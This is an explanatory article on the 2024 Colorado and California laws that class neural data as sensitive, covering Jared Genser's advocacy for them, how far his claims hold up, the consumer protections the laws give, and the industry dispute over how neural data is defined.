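# Jared Genser and the US state laws on neural data

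## The two laws of 2024 and the campaign behind them

Neural data is information that comes from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, such as the brain-wave recording that a meditation headband makes. In 2024 Colorado (HB24-1058) and then California (SB 1223) became the first US states to name it in their general privacy laws as sensitive data, the class of personal data that such laws protect most. Both bills were short. Each added neural data to an existing list without creating an agency or a new right, so consumers gained only the protections that the law already gave to data on that list.

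The Neurorights Foundation, a nonprofit based in Bethesda, Maryland, campaigned for both 2024 laws. Its chair is Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist who directs the NeuroTechnology Center at Columbia University. Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer with the Washington firm Perseus Strategies, co-founded the foundation and is its general counsel. In Bloomberg Law's *Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration*, Genser described the goal as forcing a national debate over the regulation of neurotechnology, and said California was crucial because so many of the big technology companies are there.

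### Brain recordings and privacy law

Neurotechnology means any device that records or alters the activity of the nervous system. Some devices are implanted inside the skull, like those made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The ones sold to the public are mostly headsets and headbands. They usually use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The patterns of this activity vary with a person's state of consciousness.

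The nervous system consists of the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system, which is the nerves that link them to the rest of the body. Some peripheral nerves move the muscles and carry sensation back, while others regulate the heart and gut without conscious effort. A headband measures activity in the brain, while a wristband that lets its wearer control a phone through nerve signals measures activity in the peripheral nerves. *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Facebook's purchase of a start-up to help develop a wristband for controlling devices. Both state laws cover both parts of the nervous system, which became the industry's main complaint.

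In a hospital, brain recordings fall under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records held by health care providers, insurers and their contractors. HIPAA generally does not cover recordings made outside medical care, even with a very similar device, and this gap was the campaign's starting point.

Both states already had a privacy law. The Colorado Privacy Act (CPA) took effect in July 2023. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) dates from 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020. Both laws protect data in two tiers. Personal data is anything that a company can reasonably link to a particular person, and people have basic rights over it, such as the right to see it and to demand its deletion. Sensitive data is a shorter list within personal data that includes genetic data, religious belief and citizenship, and it gets extra protection. An EEG file stored under a customer's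 account name would already have counted as personal data. Some of it may already have been sensitive too, since both laws listed health information, though a company could argue that a meditation score has nothing to do with health. The 2024 bills removed that argument by explicitly listing neural data as sensitive.

### Colorado

The idea for a Colorado law came from Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the hospital system UCHealth, who had noticed that devices used by epilepsy patients were also for sale online, without HIPAA's protection. In spring 2023 he took the idea to Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state representative, at a constituent meetup in Fort Collins. Pauzauskie recalled in Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* that Kipp's first words were "Who would be against people owning their own brain data?" Kipp told a House committee that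 Pauzauskie then arranged a meeting that included Yuste and Genser, according to Law Week Colorado's *First in the Nation Bill Would Protect Coloradans’ Biological and Neural Data*.

Pauzauskie also chaired the Colorado Medical Political Action Committee. With the foundation's support, the Colorado Medical Society first adopted its own policy on mental privacy, so that Kipp could introduce a bill the state's doctors already backed. In *Protecting Neural Data Privacy*, Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste later recommended that neurologists in other states follow the same order.

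Kipp and Matt Soper, a Republican, introduced the bill on January 10, 2024. Mark Baisley, a Republican, and Kevin Priola, a Democrat, carried it in the Senate. The House Judiciary Committee heard it on January 30. Genser testified for the foundation, and Yuste, Pauzauskie and a Colorado Medical Society representative, Omar Mubarak, also spoke in favor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB24-1058* (2024) records that two industry groups, TechNet and the State Privacy & Security Coalition, asked for changes. The committee amended the definitions and voted 11 to 0 to advance the bill.

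When a Senate committee heard the bill on March 21, Stephen Damianos, the foundation's director of technology and human rights, spoke in Genser's place. The state's Department of Law, the Attorney General's department, would have to enforce the change and sent a witness in support. The University of Denver wanted amendments, and a researcher from IBM was neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing.

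Pauzauskie spoke at both hearings as a private individual. By April, however, the Neurorights Foundation's newsletter, *Neuroage* (2024), was naming him as the foundation's medical director and counting his testimony among the foundation's own. The doctors' support was real but not wholly separate from the foundation's campaign.

The bill passed the House 61 to 1 on February 9 and the Senate 34 to 0 on March 26. Governor Jared Polis signed it on April 17, and it took effect on August 7, 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024). The process took a little over three months from introduction to signature.

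### California

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley, authored California's SB 1223, and the Neurorights Foundation sponsored it. In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who carries it and a "sponsor" is an outside organization that promotes it, whereas in Colorado the sponsors are the legislators who carry the bill. The foundation therefore had a more formal role in California than in Colorado, where it had been one of several supporters.

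Becker introduced the bill on February 15, 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on April 16, the day before Polis signed Colorado's. Genser and Yuste both took part in the hearing. At that point the bill had almost no recorded backing from California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024) lists as supporters only the foundation and the four Colorado legislators, Kipp, Soper, Baisley and Priola. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill. The committee still approved it 11 to 0, and the full Senate passed it 38 to 0 on May 21.

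By July 2, when the Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill, its supporters had grown to include the American Academy of Neurology, the California Medical Association, and the advocacy groups Oakland Privacy and Perk Advocacy. The three trade groups now registered as opposed unless Becker amended the bill further. Becker had rewritten the definition of neural data in June, and the committee passed the new version 10 to 0. Nine days later Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the board of the state's privacy agency to support the bill, partly because it would bring California into line with Colorado.

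On August 31 the Assembly passed SB 1223 by 76 votes to 0. The Assembly had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote again, and approved it 38 to 0 the same day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1223* (2024). It took effect on January 1, 2025.

Only one legislator across the two states voted no in the four chamber votes on final passage and the one vote on amendments, even though some of the best-connected lobbies in Sacramento and Denver opposed the bills. Kipp's question to Pauzauskie partly explains this. It probably also helped that each bill only extended an existing law. Genser treated the result as a beginning, and in the Neurorights Foundation's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Signs the Nation’s Strongest Neurorights Bill into Law* (2024), he called on Congress to act urgently and argued that states should not regulate the matter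 piecemeal.

### What the two laws give a consumer

That press release's title makes a large claim, and Colorado's law is the stronger of the two on permission, the point most people would think of first.

Under the CPA, a company may not collect, store, use, share or sell sensitive data without the person's consent. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)*, consent must be affirmative, freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and accepting broad terms of service does not qualify. The company must also carry out a data protection assessment, which weighs in writing the benefits of the processing against the risks to the people concerned. The lawyer Zoe Argento, in Law Week Colorado's *New Colorado Law Protects Consumer Biological and Neural Data* (2024), identified consent and the assessment as the two new obligations. As with all their personal data,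 Coloradans can also see, correct, delete and download their neural data, and can opt out of its sale and its use for targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling.

California does not require consent first. As with ordinary personal information, residents have the right to know what a business collects about them, to have the business correct or delete it, and to opt out of its sale or sharing. Sensitive status adds the right to tell a business to use the data only as far as the product reasonably requires. *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) explains that a business need not offer this added right unless it uses the data both beyond certain permitted purposes and to infer characteristics about the consumer.

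The legislature tried to go further in 2026 with AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information, including neural data. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27, according to CalMatters' *AB 1542* (2026), so Californians must still opt out if they do not want companies to sell their neural data.

California's law reaches further in one respect, because it protects people at work, while Colorado's covers them only when they act as individuals or members of a household. Both laws generally exclude data that HIPAA already regulates.

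The CPA also has a size threshold. It applies to organizations, including nonprofits, that do business in Colorado or aim products at its residents and that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Coloradans a year. The threshold is 25,000 for those that make money, or get discounts, from selling personal data. Mathews, a partner at the law firm Cooley, writes that no threshold applies to neural data in Colorado. That is hard to reconcile with the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), which as signed amends only the CPA's definitions, and Argento expected many small and even medium-sized companies to escape the law. This could be a serious gap for neurotechnology. A start-up that has sold 20,000 headbands nationwide would fall outside the CPA unless its website or app gathered data on many other Coloradans. California's law also has thresholds, based on a company's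 revenue and its trade in personal information.

Only Colorado's Attorney General and district attorneys can enforce the CPA, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, with fines of up to $20,000 for each consumer or transaction, according to Lewis Rice (2022). A company that mishandled the recordings of 1,000 people could in theory owe $20 million. In California, the Attorney General and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, share enforcement, and individuals can sue only over data breaches.

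No enforcement case over neural data appears to have become public in either state by December 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's page on the CPA lists only letters that the office began sending in July 2023 to teach businesses about the law. Piedmont Exedra's long August 2026 article on brain-data regulation, *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, mentions no case either. Neither source is a complete record of cases, so both could have missed a quiet settlement. But on present evidence, any effect of the laws has come from companies complying on their own.

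### A sleep headband under both laws

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Denver buys a headband that records her EEG overnight, scores her sleep, and uses her brain waves to tell her apart from her husband. Its maker is big enough for both states' laws to apply. Colorado's law clearly covers her recordings because the headband uses them to identify her. The law classes neural data as "biological data", a category limited to data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification.

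Before the first night, the app has to ask her permission to record, in a request specific to this data. The maker should have finished its data protection assessment by then. If she lived in Sacramento, the app would have to give her notice of what data it collects, why, how long the maker will keep it and whether it will be sold. The app could then start recording without asking her permission.

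If a mattress company offers to buy the recordings, Colorado's law requires the maker to get her consent to the sale, and her earlier agreement to sleep scoring does not cover it. California's law allows the sale until she finds and uses the opt-out, and most people leave their privacy settings alone.

Next, the maker decides to search old recordings for signs of anxiety so it can target advertisements at the customer. It needs fresh consent from the Denver customer because this is a new purpose. Here SB 1223 makes a difference for the Sacramento customer, because she can order the company to go back to only scoring her sleep. She has to find out about the anxiety project first, and the notice is her best chance of doing so.

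Both laws entitle a headband user to have the maker delete all her data, with some exceptions. In Colorado, the maker has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it explains the delay. If it ignores her request, she can complain to the authorities in either state, but she cannot sue the company over it.

The result changes if the headband came from her employer, such as a trucking firm that monitors its drivers for drowsiness. She keeps her rights under the CCPA in Sacramento, but the CPA gives her none in Denver because it does not treat a person at work as a consumer.

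## Genser's argument that consumer brain data was unprotected

Genser argued for SB 1223 before one Sacramento committee in April 2024 and another in July. In his account, companies sell the public the same kind of brain scanner that hospitals use, but without the rules that apply in hospitals. The scanners record far more than the product needs, and the companies keep the recordings and may pass them on. California's privacy law did not cover these recordings because almost nobody was thinking about them in 2018, and AI keeps getting better at interpreting them. Genser told the senators that there were "literally no protections at all" for neural data from consumer devices, according to the CalMatters transcript of the April hearing.

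That sentence was wrong about California, where the CCPA already gave people rights over consumer brain data. Most of Genser's other claims are correct, though usually only in a weaker form than he stated them.

### The same scanner under different rules

Genser said that a medical EEG scanner needs a license from the Food and Drug Administration, but the same kind of scanner sold for meditation does not. This is basically right, because whether a headset counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims for it. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) quotes the scholars Anna Wexler and Peter Reiner, who compare headset companies to sellers of dietary supplements, which avoid drug law by never claiming to treat a disease. Headset companies similarly avoid device law by promising better focus.

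Genser conflated two gaps, one in device licensing and one in privacy. An FDA license mainly concerns whether a device is safe and works. HIPAA's privacy rules depend on who holds the record, so even a licensed headset can fall outside them if the buyer deals only with the manufacturer. The 2024 state laws address only the privacy gap, so a company still needs no license to sell a meditation headband in Colorado or California.

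The quality of the scanners is harder to judge. Pauzauskie told the Assembly committee, according to the July transcript from CalMatters, that he came to the subject when someone in his research office proposed using a consumer device for medical-grade research, so at least one product looked good enough for that. But the products that Genser and colleagues surveyed range from Macrotellect's BrainLink line, which starts at $30, to OpenBCI's $25,000 Galea, and the label "medical grade" is unlikely to fit them all.

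Genser and colleagues did not test any devices. They warn about what the devices can reveal, while also citing the bioethicist Karola Kreitmair's view that the companies' claims generally "do not hold up to scrutiny". The two positions are compatible, because a headband may do nothing for its wearer's sleep and still pick up the abnormal rhythms of epilepsy. Genser and colleagues go too far in suggesting that companies scan consumers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain using a room-sized magnet. None of the products they list uses it.

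### How much the devices record

Genser told the senators that the devices download "from gigabytes to terabytes" of brain data and typically need 1% or less of it. In the written version, Genser and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the company compresses a recording to a hundredth of its size and the device needs about a hundredth of the compressed data, or one part in 10,000 of the original. They cite no source for these figures.

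An ordinary EEG headband could plausibly produce gigabytes of data, but not terabytes. A headband that has four electrodes, samples each one 256 times a second and stores each sample in two bytes would produce about 7.4 megabytes an hour, or 59 megabytes in an eight-hour night. At that rate, it would take 17 nights to fill a gigabyte and about 46 years of nightly use to fill a terabyte. A research cap with 32 electrodes, sampling at the same rate, would still take almost six years of nightly use to fill a terabyte.

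Genser gave his largest number in July, when he told the Assembly committee that one of the biggest companies claimed to have "100 million hours" of brain scans. This looks like the figure for EMOTIV, a maker of EEG headsets, but his own report gives it as 100 million minutes, or about 1.7 million hours.

The underlying point still holds, because the privacy risk does not depend much on file size. A company that collects raw EEG to score attention can later run different software on the same file to look for signs of disease. The risk depends mainly on whether the company keeps the raw signal and how it allows itself to use that data.

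### The review of 30 companies

Genser and colleagues had better evidence on that question. They searched online for products that collect neural data and are available without a doctor or researcher, and found 30 companies selling them. From August 2023 they contacted each company up to three times, and 11 replied. Two researchers separately coded each relevant policy and consulted a third when they disagreed. The team then compared the results with six sets of privacy standards, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the CCPA.

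| What the policies showed | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Policy covers only the website, not the device | 8 |
| Policy explicitly mentions neural data | 13 |
| Company may share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| Company cannot share it | 1 |
| Policy is unclear on sharing | 9 |
| Company implies that it sells data | 2 |
| Company states that it does not sell data | 4 |
| Policy does not explicitly mention sale | 24 |
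| Users can have data deleted, at least in some circumstances | 14 |
| Policy mentions encryption | 6 |

The best-known finding is that 29 of the 30 companies appear to have access to consumers' neural data with no meaningful limits. The exception may be BrainCo, which says its FocusCalm app keeps EEG data on the user's device and deletes it after each use.

The number 29 also appears for sharing, but there it is much less certain. Twenty companies stated that they could share personal information, most often with service providers. Genser and colleagues added the nine unclear ones, reasoning that a company that does not mention sharing probably does it. They treated sale the same way. Their finding that more than 85% of the companies can apparently sell data counts two that imply it and 24 that do not mention it. Buyers have good reason to worry when a company does not mention these practices,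 but the omission is a poor basis for estimating what companies do.

Genser and colleagues acknowledged that they had read only policy documents, and they made no claims about the companies' intent. Some later statements were less cautious. Genser told the Assembly committee that 29 companies were "basically harvesting massive quantities of neural data", and Pauzauskie (2024), in *JAMA Neurology*, dropped the word "appear" and wrote that the companies have access.

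The report includes two cases of actual conduct, both from outside the United States. A Chinese primary school reportedly used 50 BrainCo headbands to monitor pupils' concentration, and the full data went to the company and the teacher but not the parents. BrainCo replied that the product was for training concentration, not monitoring it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered EMOTIV to delete the brain data it had collected from a Chilean citizen.

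### The loophole in the CCPA

Genser told the Assembly committee that the CCPA had a "major loophole" because neural data is "electrical in orientation, not biological, not biometric, and not genetic". The text of the CCPA does not support a loophole that large, because it defines personal information as anything linkable to a consumer or household, whether or not it is electrical. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the CCPA's examples, which include "audio, electronic, visual, thermal, olfactory, or similar information" and inferences about a person's psychological trends.

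Before SB 1223, the CCPA's basic rights therefore applied to a brain recording tied to a customer's account. The CCPA also already limited what businesses could collect and keep to what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to their purposes, a rule aimed at the kind of excess Genser described.

Genser's argument works better if it is limited to the sensitive tier. The CCPA's definition of biometric information includes "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics", which is broad enough to cover brain waves, but only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity. A headband that only scores sleep does not do that. Genser was therefore right that most neural data was not biometric, but this was because of its purpose, not because it was electrical. The health category might still have covered neural data, but this was uncertain.

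Colorado's legislature had meanwhile classed neural data as biological data in *HB1058* (2024), which added biological data as a separate item to the CPA's list of sensitive data. The list already included genetic or biometric data that a company may process to identify someone. Genser testified for both bills. Genser and colleagues were more careful in their report, writing that people commonly take "biological data" to mean measurements of compounds such as DNA, so the term does not necessarily cover neural data.

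Other supporters made a narrower claim from the start. The American Academy of Neurology wrote only that the CCPA did not explicitly address neural data. Oakland Privacy accepted that one could call neural data a secondary form of biometric data, but still wanted the law to name it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed Colorado's bill, but its objection gives Genser's argument some support. In a letter filed alongside one from the State Privacy & Security Coalition (2024), it complained that the bill was too broad because it went beyond biometric and health data as other privacy laws define them, which implies that the existing categories left something out.

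A more serious gap remains because SB 1223 does not settle whether EEG recordings are personal information. EMOTIV excludes them in its privacy policy on the ground that they cannot by themselves identify anyone. Healium, another headset company, lists EEG data as something that can identify a person by itself. Going by the citation in the Neurorights Foundation's press release, SB 1223 adds neural data to the CCPA's list of "personal information that reveals" certain things, so a recording must be personal information before it can be sensitive. If a company can show that nobody could reasonably link its files to a person, the files probably fall outside the law, as they did before.

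Several companies keep de-identified recordings indefinitely, which matters if those recordings can later be linked to individuals. Genser and colleagues predict that consumer neural data will soon be personally identifiable, and call this "indisputable". They also acknowledge that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used an EEG system to identify the people in a dataset.

### What AI can decode

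To argue that the matter was urgent, the foundation stated in its press release that implants could turn thought into text at 80 words a minute, and that a wearable EEG scanner in an Australian study had decoded inner language with 40% accuracy. Pauzauskie told the Assembly committee that the 40% would probably rise to 80% to 90% in a couple of years.

The first number is about right. It comes from work at the University of California, San Francisco, with a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. The researchers reported a median of 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. But surgeons had placed the electrodes on her brain, and she was trying to speak, so the system decoded attempted speech, not private thoughts. Genser had also told the senators that medical implants were not his concern.

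The 40% figure bears more directly on headbands, but it is much weaker evidence. The volunteers were silently reading supplied text, so the researchers already knew the right answer. The score measures how many words in the output also appear in the correct sentence, which gives credit for common words such as "the". In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had often tested such systems by giving the program the correct earlier words of a sentence before it guessed the next one. When Jo and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with random noise, the program could perform about as well. The 40% figure is therefore poor evidence that a headband can decode inner speech, and a poor basis for predicting 90%.

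Genser and colleagues cite stronger noninvasive results, including 90% accuracy with fMRI for images that people saw and 75% for images they imagined. The Assembly committee's analysis describes another fMRI decoder, from the University of Texas at Austin, which produced text from a person's brain activity after training on 16 hours of recordings made while that person listened to stories. A headband maker doesn't have an fMRI scanner and usually doesn't have that kind of training data.

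In early 2025, decoding text from brain activity was still much more accurate with laboratory scanners than with EEG. Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, reconstructed sentences from the brain activity of volunteers who were typing them. They got 32% of characters wrong on average with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields using a large laboratory machine, and 67% wrong with EEG. AI has improved a great deal since then, so those error rates may have fallen.

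Better software cannot recover a signal that the electrodes never picked up, which limits what anyone will learn from old headband recordings. But future software may still find more in them than today's does, and it seems likelier to find medical information than words. Genser and colleagues write that consumer EEG can already reveal epilepsy, and they expect portable devices to help diagnose depression, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Becker claimed more than they did when he told the Assembly committee that companies with large databases could already detect most psychiatric conditions.

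The medical risk is enough to justify treating the recordings as sensitive. A recording can reveal a seizure disorder without revealing any thoughts, so this argument also avoids an objection from the trade group TechNet, which wrote that many scientists doubt complex thoughts will ever be decoded from brain activity.

### Consent to an unknown disclosure

Genser and colleagues also make an argument about consent that does not depend on any of these numbers. Unlike someone filling in a form, who chooses what to reveal, a person wearing an EEG headband cannot choose which parts of the brain's activity to share. The wearer also cannot know what a later analysis might find, which might even include something the wearer did not know.

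Colorado's legislature adopted this premise in the opening findings of HB24-1058. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *First-in-the-Nation Neural Data Protections Bill Passes Committee* states that users "cannot decide what specific neural information they are disclosing". The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that took no side on the bill, told the House committee that data from the nervous system is unconscious and involuntary.

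It seems right that people cannot fully know what they are disclosing when they share neural data, though the same is true of a blood sample or a DNA test. Colorado's legislature made this finding and then required companies to ask for consent, which is an awkward remedy because consent depends on understanding. California's law also relies on understanding, since a consumer has to read a notice and then object. Deletion rights and limits on collection address the problem better because they can help people who did not foresee what their recordings would reveal.

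Both amendments protect the data but do not specifically regulate the AI that decodes it. Pauzauskie told Vermont legislators in February 2026 that a thoughtful framework would not slow responsible innovation, according to Golden Dome VT (2026). That claim is more plausible for laws this narrow. A company can train a decoder on recordings its customers agreed to share, and neither amendment sets an accuracy standard for the decoder.

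## The dispute with industry over what counts as neural data

The trade groups that lobbied on the two bills mostly accepted the aim of protecting brain recordings, but they objected to the definition of neural data, which they expected to cover ordinary information about how people type, move and drive.

### Keystrokes, mice and drowsy drivers

To move a finger, the brain sends a signal down the spinal cord and along the peripheral nerves to the muscles. Everything a person visibly does therefore results from activity in the nervous system, and both bills covered information from measuring this activity. Read literally, they could cover a website's log of keystrokes, since the log records finger movements caused by the peripheral nerves.

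Andrew Kingman made this argument to the Colorado House Judiciary Committee in the State Privacy & Security Coalition's *CO HB24-1058 (Neural Data)* (2024), on behalf of more than 30 companies and six trade associations. He warned that keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks could become sensitive data. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless the committee amended it, and predicted that it would cover "almost every wearable technology device". TechNet's Ruthie Barko also asked for amendments. According to Law Week Colorado, she wanted the definition to exclude consumer technologies if scientists would not regard their data as neural.

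The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, was concerned about its members' use of cameras and sensors to detect drivers who are tired, drunk or ill. If the output counted as neural data, Colorado's law could require the driver's consent, and a driver could refuse a system that also protects other people on the road. Federal regulators had just begun work on a rule that might require alcohol detection in every new car. The alliance asked for an amendment exempting the vehicle data that such systems need.

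In California, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA signed TechNet's joint letter of April 8, 2024, which opposed SB 1223 unless Becker amended it. They repeated the examples of the mouse and the driver's camera, and added that the peripheral nerves cannot reveal anyone's inner thoughts, which arise in the brain. They wanted the bill to cover only technologies that directly measure brain activity.

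The Future of Privacy Forum, though neutral, also asked for more precise definitions. Its witness, Jameson Spivack, pointed out that "biological data" as drafted might include a person's shoe size.

The industry argument is stronger as a criticism of the drafting than as a prediction of how courts will rule. A computer mouse measures its own movement across a desk, and few judges would call that measuring nerve activity. But a company's lawyers have to plan for a broader reading, which in Colorado could mean asking for consent before logging a click. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet told California's senators that an overbroad law would also mislead consumers, because people who received a neural data notice from their watch would think it was collecting much more sensitive data than it was.

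### Colorado's identification condition

Colorado's legislators narrowed their bill mainly by limiting it to data with a particular use. The bill as introduced had no such limit and defined biological data, which included neural data, as any data that characterized a person's body or its functions.

On January 30, after the industry witnesses had spoken, the House Judiciary Committee adopted amendment L.001 (Colorado General Assembly, *House Committee of Reference Amendment*). The amendment limited biological data to data that "could be used" for identification, alone or in combination with other personal data. It also changed the definition of neural data from information that "concerns" nervous system activity to information "generated by the measurement" of that activity. Kingman's letter of the same day objected to the new phrase, so he had presumably seen a draft.

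The enacted wording came from amendment L.002, which the bill's own sponsor, Kipp, moved on the House floor on February 9. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* replaced "could be used" with "is used or intended to be used". The House adopted it 60 to 2, and the Senate did not change it.

This small change matters because of finding (2)(e) at the start of the bill. There the Colorado General Assembly declared that every brain is unique, so neural data "always contains sensitive information that may link the data" to a particular person. If that is true, all neural data "could be used" for identification, and L.001 would have excluded none of it. L.002 made the test depend on what a company does or plans to do. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Record that some neuroscientists think neural data can be as individual as a fingerprint. Even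 if they are right, the enacted condition doesn't seem to cover a company that never uses or plans to use the data to identify people.

Most commentators read the law this way. Mathews says the category is limited to data that companies use, or intend to use, for identification. *No data mining in Colorado minds* (Meyer, 2024) says the law does not protect brain data that a company collects to infer emotions or to see how the brain reacts to something. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, argues that the law might cover few consumer products, if any, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. Morrison Foerster's *More States Propose Privacy Laws Safeguarding Neural Data* (2025) also treats the condition as a limit, but adds that nobody yet knows what "for identification purposes" will mean.

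The text can also be read more broadly, so that all neural data is sensitive whatever its use. The definition of biological data states the condition, then adds in a separate sentence that "Biological data includes neural data." The opening findings also list biological data and neural data as two separate additions to the law, and attach the condition only to biological data. And if neural data had to meet the condition too, defining it separately would achieve almost nothing, because biological data already includes measurements of a person's "neural properties". In the State Privacy & Security Coalition's *CO HB24-1058 (Neural Data)* (2024), a second letter sent that March, Kingman asked how neural data differed from neural properties.

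The Neurorights Foundation has written as though the broader reading were correct. In its September 2024 press release, it counted Colorado as the first state to protect consumer neural data. Its *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) quotes the identification condition in full without mentioning that the condition might exclude anything.

The narrower reading is probably right. The law's list of sensitive data names only biological data, and the House presumably had a reason for replacing "could be used". Finding (2)(e) may establish only that brain recordings are personal data, because its words "may link the data" resemble the CPA's general test for personal data. But the result is strange, because a law meant for consumer neurotechnology probably leaves out most of the devices consumers can buy.

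Spivack had instead asked the House committee to limit the bill to identifiable biological and neural data, meaning data that someone could link to a person. Recordings stored under a customer's account would normally meet that condition, but they would meet the one Colorado adopted only if the company used them to identify the customer.

### Genser's reply in California

Genser answered the trade groups at the California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on April 16, 2024. Senator Henry Stern had just said he feared "over narrowing", because consumers cannot tell their innermost thoughts from generic brain-wave data and AI might need only a little of either. Becker asked if one of his witnesses could respond. According to CalMatters's transcript, Genser said the foundation had sent an eight-page rebuttal of the joint letter, whose writers "just simply didn't understand the technology".

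Genser gave two reasons why the bill would not cover the products industry was worried about. It applied only to technology that "connects directly to the central or peripheral nervous system", and only to data that only neurotechnology could process. He said a camera that monitors drivers for sleepiness met neither condition.

The bill before the committee was looser than that. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it defined neurotechnology as a device that "allows a connection" with the nervous system, without the word "directly". Neurotechnology had to be able to process the neural data, but other devices might be able to process it too. Genser was probably still right about the camera, since filming someone's face does not connect to their nerves in the ordinary sense. But the trade groups had asked eight days earlier for neural data to mean "direct measurement", and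 he answered them as if the bill already had a similar safeguard.

His reply fits the enacted law even less well, because Becker's amendment of June 26 removed the definition of neurotechnology. The law does not require any connection, direct or indirect. The Neurorights Foundation still wrote in its press release that neural data "can only be gathered through the use of neurotechnologies". Alston & Bird (2024) concluded that removing the term had arguably broadened the law, which could now cover future devices that read the nervous system without touching the body.

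### California's exclusion for nonneural information

The Assembly's privacy committee objected that the old wording was circular, because it defined neural data by neurotechnology and neurotechnology by its connection to the nervous system. The committee also objected that the definition's scope would have changed from year to year as the technology improved.

The June amendment instead defined neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the exclusion necessary because "all human behavior is ultimately the result of nervous system activity". Without the exclusion, any measurement of a person might count as sensitive, as the trade groups also argued.

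According to the committee's analysis, neural information includes neurons' effects on their immediate surroundings, such as electrical activity, chemical signals and changes in metabolism, while nonneural information means downstream physical effects, such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate.

The analysis also contains a good reason to reject the trade groups' request for the words "direct measurement". Instruments rarely measure brain activity directly, and a strict court could have held that even EEG does not, because its electrodes sit outside the skull. That ruling would have excluded the headbands that prompted the bill. The foundation's medical director does not seem worried by this risk. In *Written Testimony*, Pauzauskie (2026) told Vermont legislators that neural data means signals from "direct measurement of nervous system activity".

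The statute itself does not define nonneural information. Alston & Bird found this circular too. The firm thought eye tracking remained a doubtful case, because the muscles that move the eye act on signals from a cranial nerve, which is part of the peripheral nervous system. A court could consult the committee's analysis but would not have to follow it.

### Four devices under the two definitions

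The table shows whether each state's 2024 amendment would probably classify the data from four devices as sensitive. The entries apply if each company can link the data to a customer but does not use it to identify anyone. The data could still be sensitive for another reason, for example as health information.

| Device | Colorado, if neural data must meet the identification condition | Colorado, if it need not | California |
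|---|---|---|---|
| EEG headband that tracks focus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Camera that detects drowsy drivers | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Smartwatch that reads the pulse | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Wristband that reads electrical signals at the muscles | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The headband is the kind of product Genser had in mind, and its status in Colorado depends only on the identification condition. Keeping recordings under a customer's name is not enough to meet it, because the name, rather than the brain waves, identifies the customer. In California the recordings are neural data, but *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) confirms that a customer has the right to limit their use only if the company draws inferences about the customer. A focus score looks like such an inference, but the right might not apply to a headband that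 only turned brain waves into commands for a toy.

California and Colorado treat the drowsiness camera similarly, but for different reasons. California's committee classed pupil dilation and movement as nonneural, so a conclusion that the driver is falling asleep comes from nonneural information. Colorado has no such exclusion. If neural data there need not meet the identification condition, carmakers must rely on a court agreeing that filming an eyelid does not measure nerve activity. If the condition does apply, they are safer, unless the camera also recognizes the driver's face to adjust the seat, because the face data would then be used for identification.

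A smartwatch reads the pulse by shining light into the wrist and measuring how blood flow changes it. Nerves help set the heart rate, but the watch measures blood, so the reading looks like a downstream effect of nerve activity. However, California's committee treated near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light into the head to measure oxygen in the brain's blood, as a way of collecting neural information. Two fairly similar light sensors are therefore treated differently depending on whether the blood is in the brain or the wrist. That makes sense if the law is meant to protect information about the brain, but the statute's wording does not make that distinction.

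The wristband is the hardest case. When a motor nerve fires, the muscle fibers it controls produce their own electrical signal, which electrodes on the skin can detect. This signal could be classed as neural if it is treated as a neuron's effect on its immediate surroundings, but not if it is treated as the start of a movement. "Neural" seems the better label because the signal follows the nerve's firing so closely. JD Supra's *Neurotechnologies and neural data* lists wristbands of this general kind as consumer neurotechnology, and both California committees used Facebook's planned wristband as an example of the field.

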